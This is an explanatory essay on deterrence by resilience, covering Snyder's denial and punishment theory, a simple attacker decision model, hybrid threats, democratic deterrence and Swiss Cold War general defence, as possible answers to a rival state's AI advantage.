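# Deterrence by resilience: NATO, Nordic and Swiss total defence as a model for resisting a rival's AI advantage

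## Deterrence, resilience and total defence: the basic ideas

Deterrence by resilience is the idea that a country can discourage attacks by recovering from them so well that an attacker gains little. The theory comes from Cold War strategy, but it was put into practice mainly by small European states, among them Switzerland, Finland and Sweden, which spent decades preparing their whole societies to keep working through a war. NATO agreed on similar preparations in 2016. More recently, writers on AI policy have proposed such preparations for a country whose rival has more capable AI.

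In a hypothetical case, one state wants its smaller neighbour to close a foreign military base. It makes the demand in January, and the same night its hackers and saboteurs cut the electricity to the neighbour's capital. The plan depends on the outage lasting several days. By then, with no heating or card payments and hospital generators running out of fuel, the neighbour's government should find it easier to give up the base than to defend it to voters. But the grid operator keeps spare transformers, its engineers have practised restarting the network by hand, and the hospitals hold a week's fuel. Power returns the next afternoon, before the cabinet has had to discuss the demand.

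The attack worked technically, because it cut the power, but the base is still open and engineers will now close the attacker's way into the grid. If the attacker's leaders had expected this, they might not have tried. An article in The Strategist, an Australian publication on security policy, describes this as a shift in what an attacker asks, from whether it can break a system to whether breaking it will matter.

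The spare transformers limited the harm from the blackout, and would have done the same after a storm. It is much harder to establish whether knowing about them would have deterred the attacker. A country may have good reason to buy transformers even if no attacker ever changes its plans because of them.

### Punishment and denial

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act, by convincing them that the costs and risks would outweigh the benefits. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence from defence. In a passage quoted in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, he says that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A tank may deter an attack without ever firing, but it defends only if an attack comes.

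Snyder also distinguished two ways of deterring in a Princeton monograph of January 1959, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to inflict costs in return, as in the standard example of nuclear retaliation. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, and Snyder's own example was an army strong enough to stop an invader from taking territory. *Resilience* (Prior, 2018) sums up the difference for the attacker as punishment adding costs and denial taking away benefits. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to combine deterrence and defence in a single framework for deciding on security policy.

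Yamashita, drawing on Snyder's monograph, rates the damage from deterrence by punishment as high but the chance that the defender carries it out as generally low, because the defender may be unwilling to use very destructive weapons against an enemy that can retaliate in kind. Deterrence by denial threatens less damage, but the threat is easier to believe because few attackers would doubt that a country will try to defend its own territory.

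A government that cannot prove who sabotaged its power supply has nobody to retaliate against, but it can still restore the supply. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, give the difficulty of identifying attackers as one reason to take denial more seriously than Cold War strategists did. Their other reasons include one they credit to Snyder, that the means of denial are still useful after deterrence has failed. Denial also appeals to states that cannot count on a nuclear-armed ally.

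Snyder warned against separating denial from punishment too sharply. An army that blocks an invasion also kills invading soldiers, so it harms the attacker as well as denying it the gains it wanted. This overlap matters for total defence, which contains a good deal of both.

### Recovery as a form of denial

Ordinary denial stops an attack, as a fortification, a missile interceptor or a well-patched computer network does. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions running and recover. Prior traces the term to the Latin *resilire*, to spring back. Deterrence by resilience is therefore the form of denial in which an attack may succeed at first, but recovery removes most of the attacker's gain.

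Zilincik and Sweijs sort denial into four kinds by when and where each takes effect. A state can destroy the enemy's weapons before they are used, as Allied commandos tried to do when they attacked the heavy-water plants that served the Nazi nuclear programme. It can block forces on their way to the target, as Turkey did in 2022 when it closed the straits into the Black Sea to warships at Ukraine's request. It can blunt the attack at the target, with walls or air defences. Or it can make the attack pointless after the damage is done. Resilience belongs to this last kind, along with guerrilla resistance to an occupier and scorched-earth tactics, in which a retreating army destroys what the invader came for.

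The Berlin airlift of 1948–1949 is one of their examples. The Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin, and the Allies supplied the city by air until the blockade ended. They never forced the roads open, but the airlift defeated the blockade's purpose by sparing the city from having to surrender. To make computer networks resilient, engineers can hold duplicate capacity in reserve, use several different systems so that one flaw does not disable them all, and build in slack and circuit-breakers so that a failure in one part does not spread.

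Recovery removes only the gains that depend on lasting disruption. If the neighbour in the opening case had cut the power to blind the capital's radar for six hours while its troops crossed the border, restoring electricity the next afternoon would have been too late. Zilincik and Sweijs, following the strategists Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel, draw a related distinction between denying an attacker the direct impact of an act and denying it the political benefit. Governments that refuse to negotiate with terrorists are trying to deny the political benefit. The policy often disappoints because terrorists can gain more than concessions from an attack.

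Another problem is that an attacker who fails may lose very little and can then try again. Zilincik and Sweijs observe that this kind of denial often withholds benefits without imposing serious losses. In favour of resilience, they cite psychological research in which people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. By that reasoning, a state may fight harder to save weapons that an enemy threatens to destroy than to win something it never had, so resilience would be the less provocative policy. They regard this as an incomplete account of how leaders decide. They present their article as a conceptual framework and make no claim about how well any policy works.

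Pamment and Palmertz (2023), in *Deterrence by Denial and Resilience Building*, are similarly cautious, describing theory and practice in this area as in their relative infancy. They distinguish deterrence, which requires a state to understand its adversary, from resilience, which requires it to understand itself. A government can therefore understand its own power grid and still misjudge what an enemy hopes to gain by attacking it.

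Official definitions partly blur the distinction between resilience and denial. NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to prepare for, resist, respond to and quickly recover from shocks and disruptions. Because it includes "resist", this definition also covers ordinary denial. If an attacker stays away from a country that is resilient in this wide sense, strong air defences alone may have deterred it, regardless of how quickly the country could repair damage.

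### Civil preparedness and total defence

Almost everyone who mattered in the blackout was a civilian, including the grid engineers, hospital managers and fuel suppliers. Civil preparedness is the non-military part of defence planning. NATO gives it three functions: to keep the government working, to maintain essential services for the population, and to give civil support to the armed forces. Since 2016 the alliance's members have measured themselves against seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness, which cover areas such as energy, food and water, and transport. By NATO's figures, armed forces also rely on chartered or requisitioned civilian assets for around 90 per cent of military transport in large operations.

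Total defence joins civil preparedness to military defence in planning that assigns the armed forces, civil authorities, companies and citizens roles in defending the country. The Finnish term is now "comprehensive security", and the Swiss term during the Cold War was "general defence". When the Swedish Government (2015) ordered planning to resume, it cited Swedish law, which defines total defence as the activity needed to prepare Sweden for war. Every state protects its infrastructure and civilians to some degree. According to *Unpacking the varying strategic logics of total defence* (2023), total defence differed because the state organised these tasks and the military ones into one strategy and legally required civil society to take part.

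Total defence grew out of the concept of total war, which took shape in the last years of the First World War and gained ground between the wars. In his book *Der totale Krieg* (1935), the German general Erich Ludendorff treated the armed forces and the civilian population as a single whole and the entire territory of the warring nations as the battlefield. The Second World War made this the common view of what a major war would be like. *From ‘Total’ to ‘Comprehensive’ National Defence* (Berzina, 2020) cites a wartime Swedish commission on civil defence law, which concluded that if an enemy makes civil life its main target, the defence must have a civil side as well as a military one.

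Following earlier work, Berzina names five neutral European states that used total defence during the Cold War: Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Yugoslavia. None belonged to NATO or the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, so each had to rely mainly on its own strength. Yugoslavia developed its version after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Latvia also planned for total defence while it was outside NATO, but replaced it with the alliance's collective defence when it was invited to join. A small country that cannot match a large neighbour's standing army can still involve far more of its society in its defence. These arrangements can deter a possible attacker only if they exist in peacetime, when the attacker can see them.

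Yugoslavia's total defence system spread weapons, training and command posts across the country's republics so that resistance could continue under occupation. When the federation broke up, the republics used the same weapons and training to fight one another. Berzina concludes that a society needs cohesion before total defence can work, and that without it the system can endanger the people it should protect.

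Total defence can deter aggression as well as help a country recover from it. *Towards Total Defence*, a study by Jones and Maher for the Australian Army, adopts a definition under which total defence deters by increasing the aggressor's losses and making aggression less likely to succeed. Armed reservists and demolition charges under border bridges increase the losses. Grain stores and backup power help the country hold out and recover. Potential invaders had to consider all of these together, so the absence of an invasion doesn't show which of them deterred it. A rival that never sends soldiers will not face the reservists.

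### Hybrid attacks

After 1991 most of these countries let their systems shrink or turned them to other purposes. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 revived interest, and planners now often had in mind a hybrid attack, meaning hostile action short of open war. Reuters' *NATO must be ready to respond to hybrid threats, top commander says* (2025) lists cyberattacks, disinformation and sabotage of key infrastructure among the usual methods, and DefenseScoop (2024) adds sending groups of migrants to storm borders.

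The term "hybrid threat" has no single agreed meaning. In 2010 the American analyst Frank Hoffman applied it to an enemy that mixes conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime on the battlefield. According to Berzina, writers stretched the term after 2014 to cover economic, informational and diplomatic pressure. NATO still counts the use of regular forces among hybrid means, whereas the Council of the EU's *Hybrid threats* stresses that the planners of such campaigns try to avoid anything their target might regard as an act of war.

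That threshold makes resilience attractive here. A government will hesitate to answer a cut cable with missiles, particularly if it is unsure who cut it, so the threat of punishment is weak against hybrid attacks. It also cannot guard every substation. Quick repair is one of the few options left. Alexander (2025), in *Total Defence in Comparative Perspective*, likewise describes the revival of total defence as deterrence by resilience that makes disruption "costly, slow, or ineffective".

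### What an AI advantage is

An AI advantage is a state's lead over a rival in the capability or use of AI systems, which the state could turn into military, economic or political power. These are mostly general-purpose systems, able to perform a wide variety of tasks. A country may build excellent models but use them little, or use other countries' models widely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

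A state with such a lead might use it to attack. AI can help to find flaws in software, run many intrusions at once or direct weapons, and Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The state might instead use threats to coerce others. It could let a neighbour know that the neighbour's grid is open to intrusion, or warn that it will withdraw AI services on which the neighbour's banks and hospitals depend. Or it might outgrow its rivals without attacking or threatening them. If AI speeds up its research and makes its industry more productive, then after some years it will have a larger economy and a better-equipped army.

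Resilience helps much more against some of these uses than others. Spare transformers work as well after a blackout started by an AI system as after any other, provided that the attacker cannot cause new blackouts faster than engineers repair the old ones. They also weaken a threat to cause a blackout. But when a rival uses its advantage to grow faster than everyone else, there is no damage to repair, and a country could keep every service running and still fall further behind each year.

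Some strategists would respond to a rival's lead in AI by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, under a proposed regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others look to total defence, but its designers meant it for invasion and sabotage. In those cases an enemy seizes or breaks something, and the defender can hold out, make repairs and perhaps take back what it lost. The question is whether total defence would also help against a rival with better AI and, if so, whether it would deter that rival or only limit the harm.

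## How the ability to recover changes an attacker's calculation

An attacker who expects the defender to recover may still think an attack worthwhile. In the blackout case, quick repairs made the neighbour less likely to close the base, but a nervous government might have given in on the first morning. The attacker had to judge how much it could still gain despite the repairs, and whether that justified an attack.

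Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, puts the usual comparison in a simple form. An aggressor keeps the peace if the benefit from winning, multiplied by the probability of winning, minus the cost of fighting, comes to less than the payoff from the status quo. This treats winning as a single event and leaves no room for recovery afterwards. With a separate term for recovery, and with punishment split off from the attacker's other costs, a state should attack if

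p·r·B − C − E > S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds at first, and B is the value of the objective to the attacker. C is the attacker's own cost of mounting the attack, E is the punishment it expects (allowing for the chance that none comes), and S is its payoff from not attacking. The retained gain, r, is the share of the intended benefit that the attacker still has after the defender recovers. It ranges from 0, when recovery removes all of that benefit, to 1, when recovery removes none of it.

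Ordinary denial lowers p, resilience lowers r and punishment raises E. The rule does not include damage to the defender, because an attacker can do great harm without getting what it wanted.

### The threshold

Adding C and E to both sides and dividing by p·B gives the value of r at which attacking and not attacking are equally good:

r* = (C + E + S) / (p·B)

Attacking leaves the attacker worse off when r, the share of the gain it keeps after the defender recovers, is below r*. Suppose the objective is worth 100 units to the attacker and the attack has a 0.8 chance of initial success. Mounting it uses resources worth 15, the expected punishment is 5, and not attacking yields 0. Against a country that recovers badly, with r at 0.9, the attacker expects to gain 72 and lose 20, a net gain of 52. Against a country that recovers well, with r at 0.2, the expected gain falls to 16, so the attacker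 expects a net loss of 4. The threshold r* is 20 divided by 80, or 0.25, so the defender has to take back more than three quarters of the gain to deter the attack.

How much recovery is enough depends heavily on the other terms:

| Change from the example | Threshold r* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Better defences halve the chance of initial success (p = 0.4) | 0.50 |
| Expected punishment rises from 5 to 25 | 0.50 |
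| The objective is worth four times as much to the attacker (B = 400) | 0.06 |
| The attacker could gain 10 elsewhere (S = 10) | 0.375 |
| Backing down would cost the attacker 10 (S = −10) | 0.125 |

A country with good firewalls or a believable threat to retaliate can therefore deter attacks even if its repairs are slower. But excellent repairs may still not deter an attacker that wants the objective very badly. If an attack uses up none of the attacker's resources, and the attacker expects no punishment and gains nothing by waiting, the threshold is zero, so attacking is worthwhile whenever recovery leaves the attacker with any gain.

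For some attacks, r is literally a fraction. If the attacker wants to stop a port's trade for ten days and the port reopens after two, r is about 0.2. A military base either closes or stays open, so for an attack meant to close one, an r of 0.2 is better read as a one-in-five chance that the government gives in after the power goes out. Either way, r depends heavily on timing. An article in Military Strategy Magazine measures social resilience by the time a society takes to recover from a hostile campaign, but that time means little until it is compared with the time the attacker needs. For the blinded radar, r stays close to 1.

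Policy writers also aim at r when they talk about denying an attacker the political benefit. HCSS's *Guidelines for the Deterrence of Hybrid Threats* (2023) explains that resilience policy adopted this aim because governments may be unable to deter disinformation and cyber operations altogether.

Deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. With the other numbers as before, an attacker gains from attacking the country that recovers badly whenever the objective is worth more than about 28, but gains from attacking the country that recovers well only when it is worth more than 125. Resilience would then discourage the many attacks with modest aims but not the few with very large ones. Monaghan (2022), in *Deterring hybrid threats*, uses the term "restrictive deterrence" for attempts to make hostile acts rarer or milder without stopping them entirely. He recommends it for persistent,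 low-level interference, because he thinks no government can realistically deter all of something that takes so few resources and is so easy to deny.

### What the attacker believes

An attacker decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of r. Suppose r is really 0.2, but the attacker's intelligence service estimates it at 0.6. The attacker expects a gain of 28, goes ahead, and loses 4. Attackers have made this kind of misjudgement before. The defender's preparations limit the damage but fail to deter an attack that better information might have prevented. The opposite error is also possible, and a country with empty warehouses but an impressive reputation may deter attackers until one of them tests it.

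Doubt alone does not deter the attacker. If it thinks r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, its average estimate is 0.4 and it still expects to gain 12. The average falls below the threshold of 0.25 only if the attacker is more than 87.5 per cent sure that the defender is the resilient kind, with r at 0.2. It is hard to make a hostile government that confident about things like repair crews and fuel stocks.

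The rule also assumes an attacker who cares only about the average result. In the all-or-nothing version of the example, with r at 0.2, the attacker has a 16 per cent chance of winning the full 100, for a net gain of 80, and an 84 per cent chance of losing 20. The average is −4, but a leader who is drawn to risk might still attack. Monaghan, citing research from RAND, an American policy institute, writes that denial works only against risk-averse adversaries. That claim is a little too strong, because in this example an attacker who is indifferent to risk would also be deterred.

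An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt has the same 16 per cent chance, ten attempts give it an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. At a cost of 20 per attempt, the campaign still isn't worth starting, because each attempt brings in only 16 on average. If attempts were free, the attacker would go on until one worked. A defender can lower p between attempts, as the engineers did in the blackout case when they closed the attacker's way into the grid.

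### Softer targets

Suppose the attacker could gain 10 by attacking a neighbouring country instead. It will prefer that to losing 4, so the resilient country deters an attack on itself, but its neighbour is attacked instead. A country needs less resilience to divert an attacker than to make an attack on itself unprofitable. At an r of 0.3, the attacker would expect to gain 4 from attacking the resilient country and would do so if it had no alternative, but it will attack the neighbour because it can gain 10 there.

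A government concerned only with its own territory would count it as a success if its resilience led an attacker to choose a weaker neighbour instead. Pamment and Palmertz include becoming "a less attractive target" among the aims of resilience. For an alliance, this outcome may not be a success, because the neighbour could be a member.

The same thing can happen within one country. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists shifted from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. Game theorists have studied the problem mainly in the context of terrorism. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* builds on a game in which the defender first divides its resources among possible targets, and the attacker then sees the defences and strikes where its payoff is highest. The defender can try to protect a target, deter an attack or deflect it to a less important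 target, but it has to choose without knowing exactly what the attacker values. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, first considers sites where guarding one does not protect the others. He then lets the defender also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which are not tied to a single site.

If a country stocks spare transformers, an attacker may simply attack the water supply or the payment system instead. Monaghan lists the difficulty of covering every route of attack as one of the limits of resilience. He adds that political debate and the media are harder for a government to protect than physical infrastructure, because it has less power to regulate them. But he also points out that resilience starts from a society's vulnerabilities, so planners do not need to predict the form of an attack.

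### Dividing effort between denial and punishment

Since punishment also raises the threshold, a government has to decide how to split its budget between denial and punishment. Nakao models the choice as a game between Defender and Aggressor. Defender has a fixed military capacity and splits it between denial forces, which fight the enemy's forces, and punishment forces, which damage things the enemy's society values. Aggressor sees the split and either fights or keeps the peace. Defender does not know exactly how much Aggressor values the status quo, so she can make war less likely but cannot always rule it out.

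The two kinds of force bring different returns. Each unit of punishment adds the same amount to the cost of fighting. Denial works through the chance of winning, which Nakao sets for Defender at

dᵏ / (dᵏ + aᵏ)

where d and a are the denial forces of Defender and Aggressor and k is greater than 1. This formula favours the stronger side more than proportionately. A small army facing a large one has almost no chance, and adding a few soldiers barely helps. Near parity, extra forces make a large difference, and once Defender is clearly stronger they again add little.

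In Nakao's numerical illustration, k is 3 and Aggressor's denial forces have a strength of 2. A Defender with a total capacity of 1 keeps the peace with a probability of 0.20 if she spends it all on punishment, but only 0.11 if she spends it all on denial. Denial becomes the better choice above a capacity of 1.51, and at a capacity of 2 it keeps the peace with a probability of 0.50, against 0.40 for punishment. Above 2.86, Defender does best to hold her denial forces at that level and put the rest into punishment. Weak states (Nakao's example is North Korea) should therefore rely on punishment alone, evenly matched ones (Germany, Italy and Japan) on denial alone, and strong ones (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council) on both.

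Taken literally, this is discouraging for a small country next to a great power, which is the usual setting for total defence. But denial in the model means armed forces that must match the enemy's in battle. Recovery changes r instead of p, and a repair crew can restore the power supply without being stronger than the attacker's army. Small states may therefore have a form of denial that the model leaves out, provided that recovery can deprive the enemy of what it wants. If the enemy wants to occupy the country, the relative strength of the armies matters again.

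In the main version of the game, Defender scores one for peace and zero for war, so forces that would make a war less destructive don't raise Defender's score unless they also prevent it. Nakao reports similar results when Defender also cares about winning or losing. He also warns that a two-player game has limits in a world of many states. It includes no allies and no easier target for Aggressor to attack instead.

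Western governments have tended to favour denial against hybrid attacks. MCDC's *Deterrence by Punishment* (2019), an information note from a multinational defence project, describes NATO and the EU as relying on punishment to deter a conventional Russian attack and on resilience to deter hybrid ones. Monaghan cites a survey of policy documents in which about three quarters of the measures governments had planned or proposed aimed to deny attackers benefits.

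He considers resilience the right foundation but "not a strategy in itself", because it focuses on a society's own recovery and does little to influence the adversary. He thinks changing a committed attacker's behaviour also takes a credible threat of punishment. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues more bluntly that cybersecurity and infrastructure protection reduce the damage from Russian hybrid attacks but do not deter Russia. In terms of the rule, both objections concern attackers for whom C and E are so small that any realistic r is still above the threshold. In the example, raising expected punishment, E, from 5 to 25 would deter an attacker even if recovery took back only a little over half of the gain, but E is hard to raise against hybrid attacks.

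### Signals and emotions

A defender who wants to change an attacker's estimate of r has to show it evidence. Zilincik and Sweijs think denial has an advantage over punishment here, because a state can demonstrate its capabilities through exercises but can't easily prove in advance that it would be willing to punish. Misunderstandings should therefore be rarer with denial. Snyder noted that denial is also still useful if the attacker remains unconvinced.

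Recovery is probably harder to display than other kinds of denial. A foreign attaché can count tanks on parade but cannot see how long engineers would need to restart a city's grid. A national blackout exercise gives some idea, but if it goes badly it may make the country look weaker than it is, and publishing the location of spare parts would help an enemy choose what to destroy first. Monaghan accepts that resilience measures indicate resolve but says they do not communicate directly. He quotes the NATO official Michael Ruhle, who doubts that a society can deter anyone by signalling that "there's no point trying to disrupt our lives".

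Zilincik and Sweijs also look beyond costs and benefits, connecting each of their four kinds of denial with an emotion that might weaken the will to fight. Losing weapons before they can be used brings despondency, having forces stuck on the way to their target brings resignation, and a battle that is going badly brings fear. An attack that works but achieves nothing brings disappointment, which psychologists associate with feeling powerless and tending to do nothing. Zilincik and Sweijs suggest that disappointment helps explain why the Soviet Union ended the Berlin blockade.

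The same experience can also have the opposite effect. A leader whose attack has failed conspicuously may feel humiliated, or fear the shame of giving up, and so continue or escalate. The last row of the table roughly illustrates this. If the leader would lose 10 by backing down and 4 by attacking again, attacking is the better choice, and an r of 0.2 no longer deters. A defender that wants the attacks to stop may therefore do better not to celebrate its recovery too loudly, even though it also needs to publicize it.

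A third possibility is that the attacker never notices the defender's efforts and so feels nothing. Zilincik and Sweijs give hidden defences and public education about terrorism as possible examples. They call for experiments and detailed case studies to test the links between denial and emotion. For now, these links are a reason to treat the threshold as a guide to incentives rather than a prediction of what a particular leader will do.

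### Democratic deterrence

Political interference is the hardest case to fit into the rule, because nothing visibly breaks. *Democratic deterrence* (Wigell, 2019) describes how authoritarian states use covert, non-military means to divide democratic societies. According to a European Parliament study, *Best Practices in the whole-of-society approach in countering hybrid threats* (Wigell, Mikkola and Juntunen, 2021), the attacker looks for existing divisions and widens them with disinformation, secret funding for radical groups and business deals for influential people. It hopes the target will harm itself, by quarrelling until it cannot act or by freely adopting policies that suit the attacker.

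Wigell and his co-authors name four features of democracy that such an attacker exploits: state restraint, pluralism, free media and economic openness. Wigell proposes "democratic deterrence", which turns liberal values into strengths, as an alternative to restricting these features. *Democratic Deterrence* (Wigell, 2021) recommends that a government strengthen transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and civil society.

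Suppose a foreign government secretly pays a small party to split its rival's parliament before a vote on sanctions. If parties must disclose their funding, or if investigative journalists find the money first, the scheme may collapse before the vote, which lowers p. If the scheme goes ahead but voters and politicians still trust one another enough to pass the sanctions, the attacker keeps little of what it paid for, which lowers r. The Parliament study recommends measures of both kinds, including registers of foreign influence, media literacy teaching, and the integration of minorities whom an outside power might otherwise use as proxies.

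If an attacker wants to make democracy look weak and hypocritical, a government that closes newspapers to stop disinformation could help it do so. Monaghan, drawing partly on Wigell, argues more generally that too much state intervention to build resilience can heighten the sense of threat and weaken the society it is meant to protect. The study also advises that information campaigns about disinformation should not be alarmist.

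A society's recovery from interference is much harder to identify than the return of power after an outage. Distrust can build up over years, and a parliament cannot easily repeat a vote that went wrong. The attacker may also see no clear sign that its interference failed. Democratic deterrence can therefore plausibly reduce the attacker's gain, but it has only a weak way of proving this to the attacker.

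Societal resilience also does not deter everything below the threshold of war. Wigell and colleagues distinguish interference from "hybrid operations", which use sabotage, cyberattacks or criminal networks to disrupt or control a country's critical functions. As a possible example, they cite a property company with a Russian backer that bought sites near military installations and shipping lanes in the Finnish archipelago and fitted them with helipads and large piers. More than 400 police officers and commandos raided the properties in September 2018, officially over tax evasion and money laundering. Wigell and colleagues say societal resilience is not enough against such operations, and that governments also need continuity plans with private companies and more direct ways of changing an attacker's calculations.

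### Six conditions for deterrence by resilience

A government can expect its resilience to deter an attack when six conditions all hold. These conditions follow from the decision rule and its assumptions. If one of them fails, resilience may still reduce the harm from an attack.

1. Recovery can erase the gain. No repair can take back a stolen secret or undo an assassination.
2. Recovery is faster than exploitation. Once the attacker has used the disruption for its purpose, restoring the service comes too late.
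3. The attacker believes this. It decides on the retained gain it expects, even if that estimate is wrong.
4. Each attempt costs enough to matter. If failure is almost free, a small retained gain is enough to justify an attack, and AI could make many kinds of attempt cheaper.
5. No softer target or other route gives the same gain. Otherwise the attacker goes to another country, or comes back to the same one by a different way.
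6. The damage is survivable. A country that cannot bear the damage may give in before it has recovered, or may never recover.

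## Making invasion cost more than it gains: Swiss general defence

A country that cannot count on winning back what an attacker takes may still be able to make the attacker lose more than it gains. Switzerland relied mainly on this strategy during the Cold War. It had no nuclear weapons and, as a permanently neutral state, no allies, so it tried to convince every potential invader that conquering the country would not be worth the losses.

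The main statement of this idea is the *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über die Sicherheitspolitik der Schweiz* (1973), a report on security policy that the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, sent to parliament in June of that year. The army and civil defence already had their own plans. According to *Vom Scheitern einer technokratischen Vision* (2014), a study of Swiss Cold War planning, the 1973 report gave general defence the overall concept it had lacked.

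### Dissuasion and the price of entry

The Swiss Federal Council reserved *Abschreckung*, the usual German word for deterrence, for the threat of retaliation. Retaliation requires a state to survive a first strike and then destroy vital targets in the enemy's homeland, which Switzerland could not do. The alternative was *Dissuasion*, preventing war by being visibly ready to defend the country. An invader was meant to expect losses of troops, equipment, prestige and time out of proportion to anything it might win. The government wrote of raising the "entry price" and of influencing the attacker's *Rentabilitätsrechnung*, the calculation a business makes to see whether an investment will be profitable.

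In the decision rule, a higher price of entry raises C, the attacker's own cost. The attacker in the worked example has a 0.8 chance of winning 100 and faces an expected punishment of 5, so any attack that costs more than 75 leaves it worse off, even if the defender never recovers anything. Dissuasion can therefore work without resilience. It is also much easier when the prize is small. If the objective were worth only 25, the expected gain would be 20, and the original costs of 15 and 5 would cancel it.

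The Swiss Federal Council believed that an invader would gain little from taking Switzerland. It noted that the country did not, for the time being, lie where major strategic interests met, and that nobody seemed to attach special value to occupying it. In most of the wars the Council could imagine, Switzerland would be only part of a larger theatre. Swiss diplomats were also to explain to possible enemies how useful an intact Switzerland would be to them. The Council admitted that a small state has limited influence, but thought that Switzerland could have enough to change the outcome.

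The Swiss Federal Council wrote that measures can dissuade a potential enemy only if the enemy knows about them and has credible evidence of them, and that decisions about secrecy should take this into account.

### Militia, demolitions and stocks

The government ranked the army first among its means of dissuasion and civil defence second. Universal conscription and a militia system, in which most soldiers are civilians who serve part-time, produced an army of more than a tenth of the population. Switzerland could not afford modern weapons for all of them, so most had fairly simple equipment. They were to fight from the border onward, keep the enemy from achieving its operational aims and hold at least part of the country. If the enemy wore down the main forces, the remaining troops would turn to guerrilla warfare.

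A militia needs time to mobilise, which made a surprise attack especially dangerous. The Swiss Federal Council therefore wanted to raise readiness in stages, as early as possible in a crisis, so that no invader could hope to occupy the country before the army was in place. It also wanted an enemy to expect resistance under occupation, but judged the dissuasive effect too small to replace a strong defence, because resistance could begin only after the country had lost territory.

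Demolition deters differently, by destroying what the invader wants to capture. The army was to make clear that an invader would find installations destroyed or unusable, and Swiss planners also prepared to disable factories and stocks of goods. Bridges and tunnels would be blown up for the same reason, since an army that wants a route across the Alps gains little by capturing a blocked tunnel. In the decision rule, this lowers the retained gain, r, through destruction instead of repair. The defender would lose the tunnel too, so an attacker may doubt that the defender would blow it up.

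Supplies were a weak point. In 1973 Swiss farms met only slightly more than half of the country's food needs, Switzerland had none of the economically important raw materials, and imported oil had largely replaced coal. The Swiss Federal Council concluded that in a crisis the country would have to live mainly on stocks, stored in many places and distributed fairly. Some of these were compulsory stocks, which are reserves of basic goods that the state requires private companies to hold. Stocks supported deterrence by letting the population and the army hold out for longer, so that an invader would face the prospect of a long war as well as losses in battle.

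The government also expected to lose some of its command posts. If one authority stopped working, neighbouring or lower-level ones were to take over its tasks. The Swiss Federal Council saw the country's federal structure, with its many cantons and communes, as an advantage for this.

### Shelters and nuclear blackmail

Underground shelters are the most prominent part of Swiss general defence. A federal law of 4 October 1963 requires builders to include a shelter in every new dwelling or pay a charge. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, puts the charge at 400 to 800 francs per person. Under the official rule, stated in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Protective structures*, every inhabitant should have a shelter place. Today the duty to build helps the cantons close local gaps and keep up with population growth.

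At the end of 2022, according to figures from the same office reported by Swissinfo, Switzerland had about 9.3 million places in nearly 370,000 shelters, 9,000 of them public. That was enough for 107 per cent of its roughly 8.7 million inhabitants, although five cantons had fewer places than people. Swissinfo gives 8.6 million places and 114 per cent coverage for 2006, so the country added places but its population grew faster. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* explains that planners count only people who have lived in Switzerland for more than a year, and that owners may use their shelters as cellars, playrooms or archives in peacetime.

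The Swiss Federal Council intended shelters to save lives and also to help the country resist blackmail. A nuclear power might threaten to destroy Swiss cities unless the government met a demand, such as letting its troops pass through. A frightened public might then put ministers under extreme pressure to give in. The better protected the population was, the freer the government would be to refuse. The Council also expected a blackmailer to worry about international reactions and to carry out its threat in steps, if at all, so a firm answer would give the government time for countermeasures.

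In terms of the six conditions, shelters make the damage more survivable, so a blackmailer is less likely to get its way by threats alone. The Swiss Federal Council supported this with reasoning, not an actual case. It acknowledged that a direct attack with weapons of mass destruction would put the nation's physical survival in doubt, and that governing people living in shelters would be almost unimaginably difficult. Threats are also easy to make, so a blackmailer that fails can try again. Shelters would still protect people from fallout after a nuclear war between other countries.

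### Why Germany did not invade in 1940

The best-known evidence for dissuasion predates the 1973 report. In the spring of 1940 Germany invaded Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, but it never invaded Switzerland. Many Swiss grew up hearing that the army's readiness to fight on in the Alps had kept the Germans out.

Swiss readiness does little to explain why Germany did not invade in the months before France fell. In *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940*, a working paper based partly on Swiss, French and British diplomatic records, Farquet (2022) finds that no German plan for the French campaign involved crossing Switzerland. Switzerland's terrain made it a poor route around France's border fortifications. The Swiss army intended to fight, but it could probably have held out for only about two days before needing French divisions, and its commanders had secretly arranged for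 French help.

The danger grew after the French armistice. From 25 June to November, German staff officers drafted plans for invading Switzerland, generally known as Operation Tannenbaum. According to Farquet, they judged 9 to 11.5 divisions enough in six of the eight drafts. Over roughly the same period, Switzerland cut its active troops from about 450,000 to 150,000. General Henri Guisan, the army's commander, moved most of the remaining troops into the Alps, to what became known as the *réduit national*, or national redoubt. In an invasion, the army would have given up most of the country, including the main cities.

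The redoubt was not yet operational that summer, so it can hardly have prevented an invasion then. Farquet sees it partly as a concession to Germany, which wanted the Swiss to demobilise. The redoubt allowed them to do so while appearing to strengthen their resistance. German planners thought they could defeat it by siege.

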